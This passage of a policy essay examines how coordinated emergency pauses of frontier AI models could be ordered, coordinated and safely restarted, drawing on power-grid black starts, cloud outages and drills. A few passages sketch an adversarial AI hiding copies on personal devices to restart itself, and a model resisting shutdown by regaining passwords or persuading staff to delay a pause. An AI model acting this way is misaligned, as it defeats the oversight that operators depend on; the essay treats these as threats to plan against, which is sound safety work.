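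R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, raises the more basic objection that all software has flaws that need repair, so a government that can stop a model over one flaw will always have a reason to stop any model. This worry is serious when the company is already in a dispute with the government, as Anthropic was. A threshold of demonstrated harm, like the one for deaths and damage in the Kill Switch Act, would limit such abuse but also prevent the government from acting before the harm occurs.

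One option is to require less evidence for a short or partial stop than for a long one. Officials could limit a model's tools for a day on credible evidence of danger, but would need an independent technical finding to extend the limit or withdraw the model. This would reduce the risk to customers from a mistaken order. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) warns that a sudden government shutdown could interrupt a business unless it has a second model ready. The business needs that second model even without the bill, because a technical failure at the provider could cause the same interruption.

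### Why a company might not stop alone

Suppose a provider finds a dangerous flaw in its model. Stopping for a day would cost it $30 million in sales, plus $100 million from customers who leave for competitors and don't return. The provider estimates that keeping the model running that day carries a 2% chance of a disaster causing $20 billion of damage, so the expected damage is $400 million. But it would pay for only a tenth of that, or $40 million, and other people would bear the rest.

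The company would lose $130 million by stopping alone and save itself $40 million. If its competitors have the same flaw and they all stop together, its customers can't switch to a competitor, so stopping costs it only $30 million, less than the $40 million it saves. These figures are invented, but the pattern holds whenever a company bears the whole cost of its own pause and only part of the cost of a disaster. A rule that applies to all the companies can change the decision even if none of them becomes more public-spirited.

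The June order, by contrast, applied to one company, and Rozenshtein cites reports that the government had no plans to restrict comparable models. If Anthropic was right that those models could find the same flaws in code, the order moved customers to Anthropic's competitors without removing the ability that worried officials.

### Competition law

Competition law in the United States and the EU generally forbids competitors to agree to restrict supply, because companies that stop selling at the same time don't lose customers to one another, whatever their reason for stopping. A provider can stop by itself with little legal risk, and it can usually warn others about a security flaw. A private agreement to stop together, or about which customers each provider will serve afterwards, carries much more legal risk.

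A binding government order would largely remove the antitrust risk of the pause itself. The US Defense Production Act offers a model for protecting companies while they prepare for one. It gives them a defence against antitrust claims if they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has sponsored and approved. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used this in 2020 to let competing companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. AI providers could use a similar agreement to reserve capacity for each other's most urgent customers. Officials would need to attend the meetings and keep prices off the agenda.

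### Cloud companies, borders and open weights

Cloud companies that host a developer's model sell access to it under their own contracts, and they may be the only ones who know who some of the customers are. The Kill Switch Act would cover a cloud company that earned $500 million from such a model, but not one that earned less. It is also unclear whether an order to the developer would bind a cloud company that hosts the model. The simplest remedy would be for the developer's contracts to require every host to obey a stop instruction within a set number of minutes and to keep its own list of critical customers.

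Foreign customers have less protection. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that the June order weakened the cyber capabilities of allies around the world. Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that people shouldn't interpret the order as a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or any other ally. He is probably right about the motive, since Americans lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon would lose access whatever the motive, and the French government had no part in the decision. Governments could at least agree to warn each other before an order takes effect, and to treat foreign hospitals like domestic ones when they assign exemptions and spare capacity.

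Open-weight models limit what any such agreement can achieve. A government can order websites to remove the files and cloud companies to stop running them, but copies on private machines will keep running. Hugging Face used a Chinese model to fight the July intrusion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Its co-founder Thomas Wolf concluded that defenders need access to nearly the best tools "within hours or even minutes". If a coordinated pause stopped all the leading commercial models, open-weight models might be among the few strong tools left for defending networks. Rushing to remove them too could leave defenders without strong tools, while attackers kept the copies they had already downloaded.

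### What an international halt would need

A worldwide pause would need action by governments as well as companies. Barnett and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about extinction from AI, set out the technical requirements in 2025. Governments would have to know where specialised AI chips are, which they could learn by tracking sales and concentrating the chips in registered data centres. Inspectors or monitoring equipment would have to confirm that the chips had stopped or were doing only permitted work. Governments would also need to oversee chip manufacturing, and companies would have to protect their model weights so that nobody could restart a model elsewhere.

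Most of this would take years to build, and much of it is meant for a long halt in development. An emergency pause of a few days could work with less. If nearly all the dangerous inference runs in the data centres of a few companies in a few countries, those governments could pause first and verify compliance later. But each would want evidence that the others had stopped, because a country that paused alone would give up an economic and perhaps military advantage. Competing companies face the same problem, except that no higher authority can bind countries the way a government can bind companies.

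Somani and colleagues, in their 2025 report for the research organisation RAND, focus on preparing for loss-of-control incidents. They divide this into detection, escalation, and containment, and want developers and governments to plan in advance how they would handle each stage together. This is more modest than MIRI's programme and more achievable. Two governments that disagree about whether to halt AI development could still exchange the names of officials who can be reached at any hour and agree on what a warning should contain.

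### An AI counterpart to the grid's coordinators

Power companies faced a similar problem and partly solved it. In North America, reliability coordinators monitor the grid across many companies' territories. NERC's standards let them order those companies to take actions such as changing a power station's output or disconnecting customers. A company must comply unless the instruction would be unsafe, unlawful or physically impossible. The coordinator doesn't own the lines, but it doesn't need to negotiate with the companies while lines overload. The 2003 blackout showed the limits of this arrangement, because MISO was the coordinator for FirstEnergy's area but had lost much of its ability to monitor the grid.

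No one coordinates AI providers in this way. A coordinator would need to know how much spare capacity each provider has, which urgent services depend on that provider, and whether those services' fallbacks are working. It would also need authority over both the providers that stop and those that keep running, and a way to communicate directly with the grid operators.

| Candidate | What it could contribute | What it lacks |
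|---|---|---|
| CISA | Contacts with critical industries, and an ordering power if the bill passes | A live view of AI providers' capacity |
| The Commerce Department's AI testing centre | Knowledge of what the models can do | Power to issue orders |
| European Commission | Power to restrict models in the EU | Reach outside the EU, and a procedure for acting within hours |
| Large cloud companies | A view of demand on their own machines | Independence, since they sell or invest in competing models |
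| An industry association | Direct contact with the providers' engineers | Power over members that refuse, and over non-members |

In the United States, CISA looks like the best starting point for a coordinator, because a pause is mainly a problem of keeping essential services running. The Commerce Department could provide the technical judgement about the model. Providers could report their spare capacity to CISA in confidence rather than to one another, which would reduce the competition problem. A minister would still decide whether to order a pause. The coordinator would set the sequence of steps and tell the remaining providers what to make room for.

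Such an office would hold commercial secrets from every large AI company and a list of the services most worth attacking, and a government could misuse its powers. Limiting it to temporary instructions, with a public record afterwards, would reduce the risk of misuse but would not make the secrets or the list any safer.

The coordinator would also have to operate every day. The FAA could clear US airspace in 2001 because its command centre already managed ordinary traffic. An office that waited years for its first emergency would probably have outdated data and staff whom the providers had never met. The coordinator could work on ordinary AI outages. When one provider failed, it could track where the demand went and ask the other providers to protect service for urgent customers.

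## How could paused services be restarted, and the procedure tested beforehand?

Ending a pause can cause new failures, even if the pause went smoothly. Power companies have long planned for restarting a grid after a total blackout, yet several attempts failed when Spain and Portugal had to do it in April 2025. Restarting software carries another risk, because it can stay overloaded long after the original fault is gone.

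### Starting a grid from nothing

Most power stations need electricity to start, since their pumps, fans and controls run on it. After a blackout, a grid company begins with the few stations that can start alone, often hydroelectric ones. Engineers call this a black start, and it goes roughly like this:

1. A self-starting station energises a line to a second station.
2. The second station uses that power to run its own equipment and starts.
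3. Operators connect customers in small blocks, so that the generators can keep up.
4. The powered areas, called islands, grow until operators can match their frequencies and join them.

Customers use more power than usual when supply returns. On a normal day only some of a town's fridges and heaters are running at any moment, but after an outage they all start together. *Power Distribution System Blackstart Restoration Using Renewable Energy* (2025) describes a rush of current lasting seconds, then minutes or hours in which demand can be several times its normal level. An outage of only ten minutes can be enough to raise demand significantly, according to *A Two-Stage Service Restoration Method for Electric Power Distribution Systems* (2020). In the model used there, demand stays at a peak for a while and then falls exponentially:

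demand = Sd + (Su − Sd) × e^(−k(t − t2))

Su is peak demand, Sd is normal demand, t2 is when demand begins to fall, and k sets how fast it falls. Suppose a district that normally uses 10 MW takes 25 MW for the first half hour after reconnection, and the excess then halves every 30 minutes. An island with 40 MW of generation could normally supply four such districts, but during the restart it can connect only one at first and has to wait about 78 minutes before connecting the second.

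### Sixteen hours in Spain and Portugal

After the Iberian blackout, which began with a cascade of high voltage, Spain and Portugal had to restart their grids at the same time. Gouverneur (2025) explains in *Blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025* that Spain began with power from France and Morocco and added black starts, while Portugal began with black starts and later got help from Spain. The times below come from ENTSO-E's preliminary account (2025).

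| Time | Step |
|---|---|
| 12:33 | Blackout |
| 12:44 | First line from France energised |
| 13:04 | Link to Morocco energised |
| By about 13:30 | Several Spanish hydro plants had begun black starts |
| 16:11 and 17:26 | Portugal's two black-start plants running, after failed attempts |
| 18:36 | First line between Spain and Portugal energised |
| 00:22 | Portugal's transmission grid complete |
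| About 04:00 | Spain's transmission grid complete |

*Future-Proofing GB's Power System*, a review by Britain's grid operator, NESO, reports that half of the demand was back by 22:00. The Spanish operator, Red Eléctrica (2025), reports that 99.95% was back by 07:00.

Black starts failed in Galicia, Andalusia and several other regions of Spain, so operators had to energise those regions from their neighbours. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* attributes delays to failed telephone systems at local network companies and power stations, some black-start units that were hard to start, and solar panels that nobody could control, which upset the balance of small isolated sections of the grid. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre España credits the relatively quick recovery partly to the simulator Red Eléctrica uses to train its staff.

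Working neighbours made a great difference. For AI services, the neighbours are the providers that didn't pause, which can keep serving customers while the paused one reopens slowly. If every provider has paused, the first to return could face everybody's demand. With four equal providers, each normally running at 70% of capacity, that demand would be 280% of the first one's capacity. It would have to admit only its own customers, or only urgent work, until the others were back.

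A restart can also depend on the very thing that was shut down. Most black-start units in Texas burn natural gas, but companies usually can't produce or move gas without electricity, according to a joint study quoted in EUCI's *Coordination of Texas electric and natural gas sectors*. Engineers who rely on the paused model to diagnose its servers would have a similar problem, so an AI company should check beforehand that everything needed for a restart, including the login system, works without that model.

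### When retries keep a service down

In 2021 the computer scientist Nathan Bronson and colleagues described what they called metastable failure, in which something overloads a system and the overload continues after the original cause has gone. Retries of failed requests often keep it going.

Suppose a provider can answer 1,000 requests a second and normally receives 800. Customers' software makes up to three attempts at each request, waiting ten seconds for an answer each time. The service stops for an hour, and customers still want half of the 2.88 million answers they missed. If those 1.44 million requests arrive in the first minute after reopening, the provider receives 24,800 requests a second. Most time out before it can answer them, and customers' software sends them again. The servers may then spend nearly all their time answering requests that have already timed out.

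Even if customers then abandon the backlog, the service may not recover. The usual 800 requests a second, at three attempts each, make 2,400, still more than twice the capacity. This provider could count on recovering by itself only if normal demand were below 333 requests a second, since

normal demand × attempts per request

has to stay within capacity. A service can run for years above that level without trouble, until an interruption tips it over.

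The remedy is for the provider to immediately refuse most requests and tell customers' software when to try again. Refusing a request also uses capacity. If it uses a hundredth as much as answering one, turning away 24,000 requests a second uses as much capacity as answering 240, so the provider accepts only about 750 a second at first. Once the rush has spread out, it accepts 950 a second, which covers the 800 new requests and 150 from the backlog, and clears the backlog in about two hours and 40 minutes. Customers can help by limiting their retries to a tenth of their new requests. Total demand then can't exceed 880 a second, which the provider can handle.

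Amazon Web Services (AWS), the largest cloud company, had a failure of this kind on 20 October 2025. By its own account, two automated programs clashed while updating the internet address of a database service in northern Virginia and left the record blank. Engineers restored the address within three hours. But a separate system that keeps track of AWS's physical servers had lost contact with many of them during the fault. It tried to reconnect to so many at once that attempts timed out and went back into the queue.

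AWS had no established procedure for this. After trying several other steps, the engineers limited incoming work at 04:14 Pacific time and restarted parts of the system, which caught up by 05:28. Customers couldn't start new virtual servers normally until 13:50, more than 11 hours after the original repair. The company promised a new set of tests for this recovery process and limits on incoming work based on the length of the queue.

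Restarting services also raises electricity demand. When Facebook's services went offline for about six hours in October 2021, power use at individual data centres fell by tens of megawatts. Facebook's engineers restored services gradually, because a sudden return could have damaged electrical systems and caused new crashes. After a pause of several days, grid operators may have shut down power stations that take hours to start, so they need notice of the restart as much as of the pause.

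### Repairs that need hands

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed every time they started and so couldn't receive the fix. Somebody had to start each one in a special mode and delete a file, often after finding a recovery key for the encrypted disk. Six days later, CrowdStrike reported that about 97% of the usual number of Windows machines running its software were online again.

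A pause could create a lot of work for the people restarting services. A company can cancel the passwords of 50,000 AI agents with one command, but it may want a person to check each agent's unfinished jobs before giving it a new password. If each check takes five minutes, the work would take about 4,200 hours, or just over five eight-hour shifts for each of 100 people.

AI services have also tended to take longer to repair than ordinary software. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) studied Microsoft's records from June 2020 to February 2024. Incidents in generative AI services took about 70% longer to bring under control than those in other cloud services, with an average of 1.12 time units compared with 0.65. Microsoft doesn't disclose the length of a unit.

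| | Generative AI services | Other cloud services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents reported by people rather than automatic monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among monitor reports | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Incidents resolved by improvised fixes | 22.4% | 54.7% |

Nearly half of the AI services were still in development or preview, so the gap may have narrowed since. The finding that engineers resolved incidents faster with a written troubleshooting guide probably still holds.

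In 14.5% of the serious AI incidents, the model ran and reported no error but gave a bad answer, or a filter for harmful content malfunctioned. A provider that reopens therefore has to check answers and safeguards as well as servers. Chen and colleagues also found that programming errors caused 21.5% of the serious incidents, while engineers ended only 7.6% by changing code. They usually chose something faster, such as returning to an earlier version. Restoring service before repairing the cause makes sense in an ordinary outage, but after an emergency pause it could bring back the danger that prompted the pause.

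### Deciding that the danger is over

Gruetzemacher argues that recovery requires people to neutralise the threat before they relax the measures that contain it, because otherwise the situation returns to what it was before the stop. After an accident, disabling the mechanism through which agents were triggering one another may be enough. But an adversarial AI may have hidden copies of itself on many personal devices. He imagines a small program that monitors the news for signs that restrictions are easing and then restarts the model.

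Nobody could prove that no such copy exists. The surest response he considers is to leave some restrictions in place indefinitely or replace the network and computing equipment, which he thinks people are unlikely to do unless the damage has been close to existential. For other cases, he recommends restarting in a "safe mode" for diagnostics until people have verified that the threat is gone. For a commercial model, a restart could follow these steps:

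1. Engineers reproduce the danger on an isolated copy and show that their repair stops it.
2. A separate team checks the evidence and looks for other copies, stolen passwords and jobs that agents had scheduled.
3. The provider reopens to a small group without tools, and staff test the safeguards and read a sample of answers.
4. More customers return in groups. Urgent services join once the model has run steadily, and they keep their fallbacks running alongside it for at least a day.
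5. Agents that act without approval return last, with new passwords.

Office chatbots should restart before a hospital's AI services if the hospital's fallback is working, because a second sudden stop would harm the hospital more than another day of waiting. If the fallback is failing, the hospital should move up the queue, with staff checking every answer.

Pressure to reopen grows as losses mount, whether or not the evidence has improved. Before a pause begins, officials and providers should therefore agree on the evidence they will require for a restart. They should also keep the stop procedure ready during the restart, since a new warning at that point would deserve a quicker response than the first.

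### What existing drills have found

US power companies must test each black-start unit at least once every three years. The unit must start while isolated from the grid and energise a substation's busbar. Passing the test doesn't show that the unit can start the next power station. One black-start unit failed at that step in South Australia's blackout of September 2016, according to a study by FERC.

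FERC and its partners studied nine companies, some of which ran expanded tests that sent power to the next station. Those companies learned enough to correct their computer models and rewrite parts of their restoration plans, but they had to disconnect sections of the working grid and post extra staff at substations to run the tests. Some companies couldn't find a time or place to run one without interrupting customers.

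After the Iberian blackout, the European expert panel recommended realistic black-start tests and joint training at least every three years, along with telephones that work for 24 hours without public networks. NESO runs exercises with the rest of the British power industry every year. By the end of 2026, it must be able to restore 60% of each region's demand within 24 hours and all of Britain's within five days. A government could set a similar target for urgent AI services, and companies could test their restart procedures against it.

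NERC has held the GridEx exercise every two years since 2011, most recently in November 2025. Power companies and officials respond to simulated cyber and physical attacks without touching live equipment. One recommendation after the 2019 exercise was to plan restoration more closely with telecommunications companies. The telephone failures in Spain and Portugal suggest that this was good advice.

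**Market-wide recovery tests.** US share markets closed for two days in October 2012 because of Hurricane Sandy. The New York Stock Exchange had a plan for fully electronic trading, but many firms were reluctant to rely on a system they had hardly tested. Exchanges must now run recovery tests with their most important member firms at least once a year, and coordinate these tests across the industry. Firms connect from backup sites and send test orders on a weekend. This shows that the connections work, but not how they would cope with a very busy trading day.

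Hospitals practise working on paper in case their electronic records fail. Larsen and colleagues (2018) studied 76 safety reports from real failures at American hospitals. In nearly half, the hospital had no downtime procedure or staff hadn't followed it, and the most common problems involved laboratory tests. A written plan isn't enough, and drills should include the laboratory as well as the ward.

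Chaos engineering means switching off live components on purpose to see whether the service survives. Netflix began doing this around 2010 with a program that shut down servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. Netflix later practised losing a whole cloud region. When AWS's database service failed in Virginia in September 2015, the company moved its traffic elsewhere and had only a brief disruption.

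Facebook ran similar drills, which its engineers said helped them restore services safely after the 2021 outage. But they had never practised losing the network that connects all their data centres, which is what failed. A coordinated pause would also go beyond what any single provider can practise alone.

Exercises about AI itself have mostly been discussions. In Robot Insurgency, which RAND published in 2025, participants played senior US officials who had to respond to cyberattacks before they knew who or what was behind them. They rehearsed the decision to act, but not the shutdown or the restart. There seems to be no public record of several AI providers switching off live services together as a drill, and the AI Kill Switch Act wouldn't require such a drill.

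### A test programme

A sensible programme would start with tests that can't hurt anyone and move on only after each step has worked. The limits in this table are illustrative.

| Step | What to measure | When to stop |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Map which services depend on which models | Share of critical services with a known model and a named fallback | If the map leaks or people outside the project gain access |
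| 2. Talk through a pause and restart around a table | Minutes to reach each decision-maker; decisions that nobody has authority to make | If a real incident needs the participants |
| 3. Simulate both with copies of real traffic | Requests lost; time until the queue clears | If test traffic reaches a live service |
| 4. Switch off one use for 15 minutes | Share of the work that the fallback completes correctly | If anyone is at risk, or errors pass an agreed level |
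| 5. Switch off one provider in one region for an hour | Load on other providers; further failures; change in electricity demand | If a provider refuses urgent work or passes 90% of capacity, or the grid operator objects |
| 6. Switch off several providers in one region together | The same, plus how well the companies coordinate the restart | At the first sign of trouble in an urgent service, or under any rule from step 5 |

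A company needs to map its AI dependencies before testing, because a test could otherwise switch off a service that nobody knew about. Asking suppliers isn't enough, so the company can also check network records to see which AI providers its software contacts, though these won't reveal a model that a supplier uses through its own servers.

The simulation in step 3 should include the restart, with customers' software retrying as it does in real life. If engineers test only the shutdown, they could miss a metastable failure. They can send the simulated service more requests than it can handle, then check that it recovers once the extra load is gone.

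Stopping a live test means restarting the service, so a stopping rule protects people only if the restart works. Step 4 should therefore begin with a use such as summarising old documents, where a failed restart would merely be annoying. A hospital could later run the test on one ward with extra nurses present. At the end of each step, the participants should fix what went wrong and run the test again.

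Steps 5 and 6 would provide the first real measurements of how far failures spread. If a test stops 200 services and ten others fail as a direct result, each stopped service has caused 0.05 further failures on average. This average is m in the branching process, at least for its first stage. A value near 1 would be a strong reason not to run a bigger test until the fallbacks improve.

The last step is risky. Its organisers would need customers' consent, the grid operator's help and probably a government sponsor, so that competitors can plan it together legally. A few minutes at a quiet hour would be enough for a first test. Some governments may reasonably decide that step 6 isn't worth the danger. They would then have to rely on steps 3 and 5, and accept that nobody has seen the providers reopen together.

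### Faults that a drill doesn't reveal

Equipment that passes its tests can still fail in the conditions in which it is needed. During a severe winter storm in December 2022, outages hit more than 150 American generating units designated for black start (restarting the grid after a blackout), with about 19,000 MW of capacity. NERC's *Blackstart Resource Availability and Readiness in the Eastern and Western Interconnections* (2025) recommends testing such units in extreme cold where possible, and checking that dual-fuel units can switch fuels. It also recommends that companies make sure they could get emergency permission to exceed pollution limits during a blackout, which a purely technical test would not check.

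Testers can also deliberately make a test easier than a real restart. Some companies in FERC's study turned off certain protective devices to keep them from interrupting the test. An AI provider might similarly give a fallback extra capacity during the test, or leave out its most difficult customers. Testers should record every such change with the results, because the test didn't cover whatever was changed or left out.

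People behave differently when they know the date of a test. A manager may schedule more staff, postpone difficult work and leave the backup system running overnight. Texas uses unannounced black-start tests, and hospitals and AI providers could run small tests this way within agreed limits. The date of a large test can't stay secret because patients' safety depends on preparation, but organisers could keep the exact fault secret or tell the team halfway through that the main fallback has also failed.

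The AI may also behave differently in a real emergency than in a drill. A drill with a cooperative model shows that the switch works, but not that it would work against a model trying to keep running. Testers can partly address this by having people play the model's part on an isolated system and try to keep copies running, regain passwords or persuade staff to delay the pause.

A fallback that works in all 30 of its tests could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Even that upper bound assumes the tests resemble a real pause. A 15-minute test gives little evidence of how the fallback would work on the third day, when staff are tired and the work they put off on the first day has become urgent.
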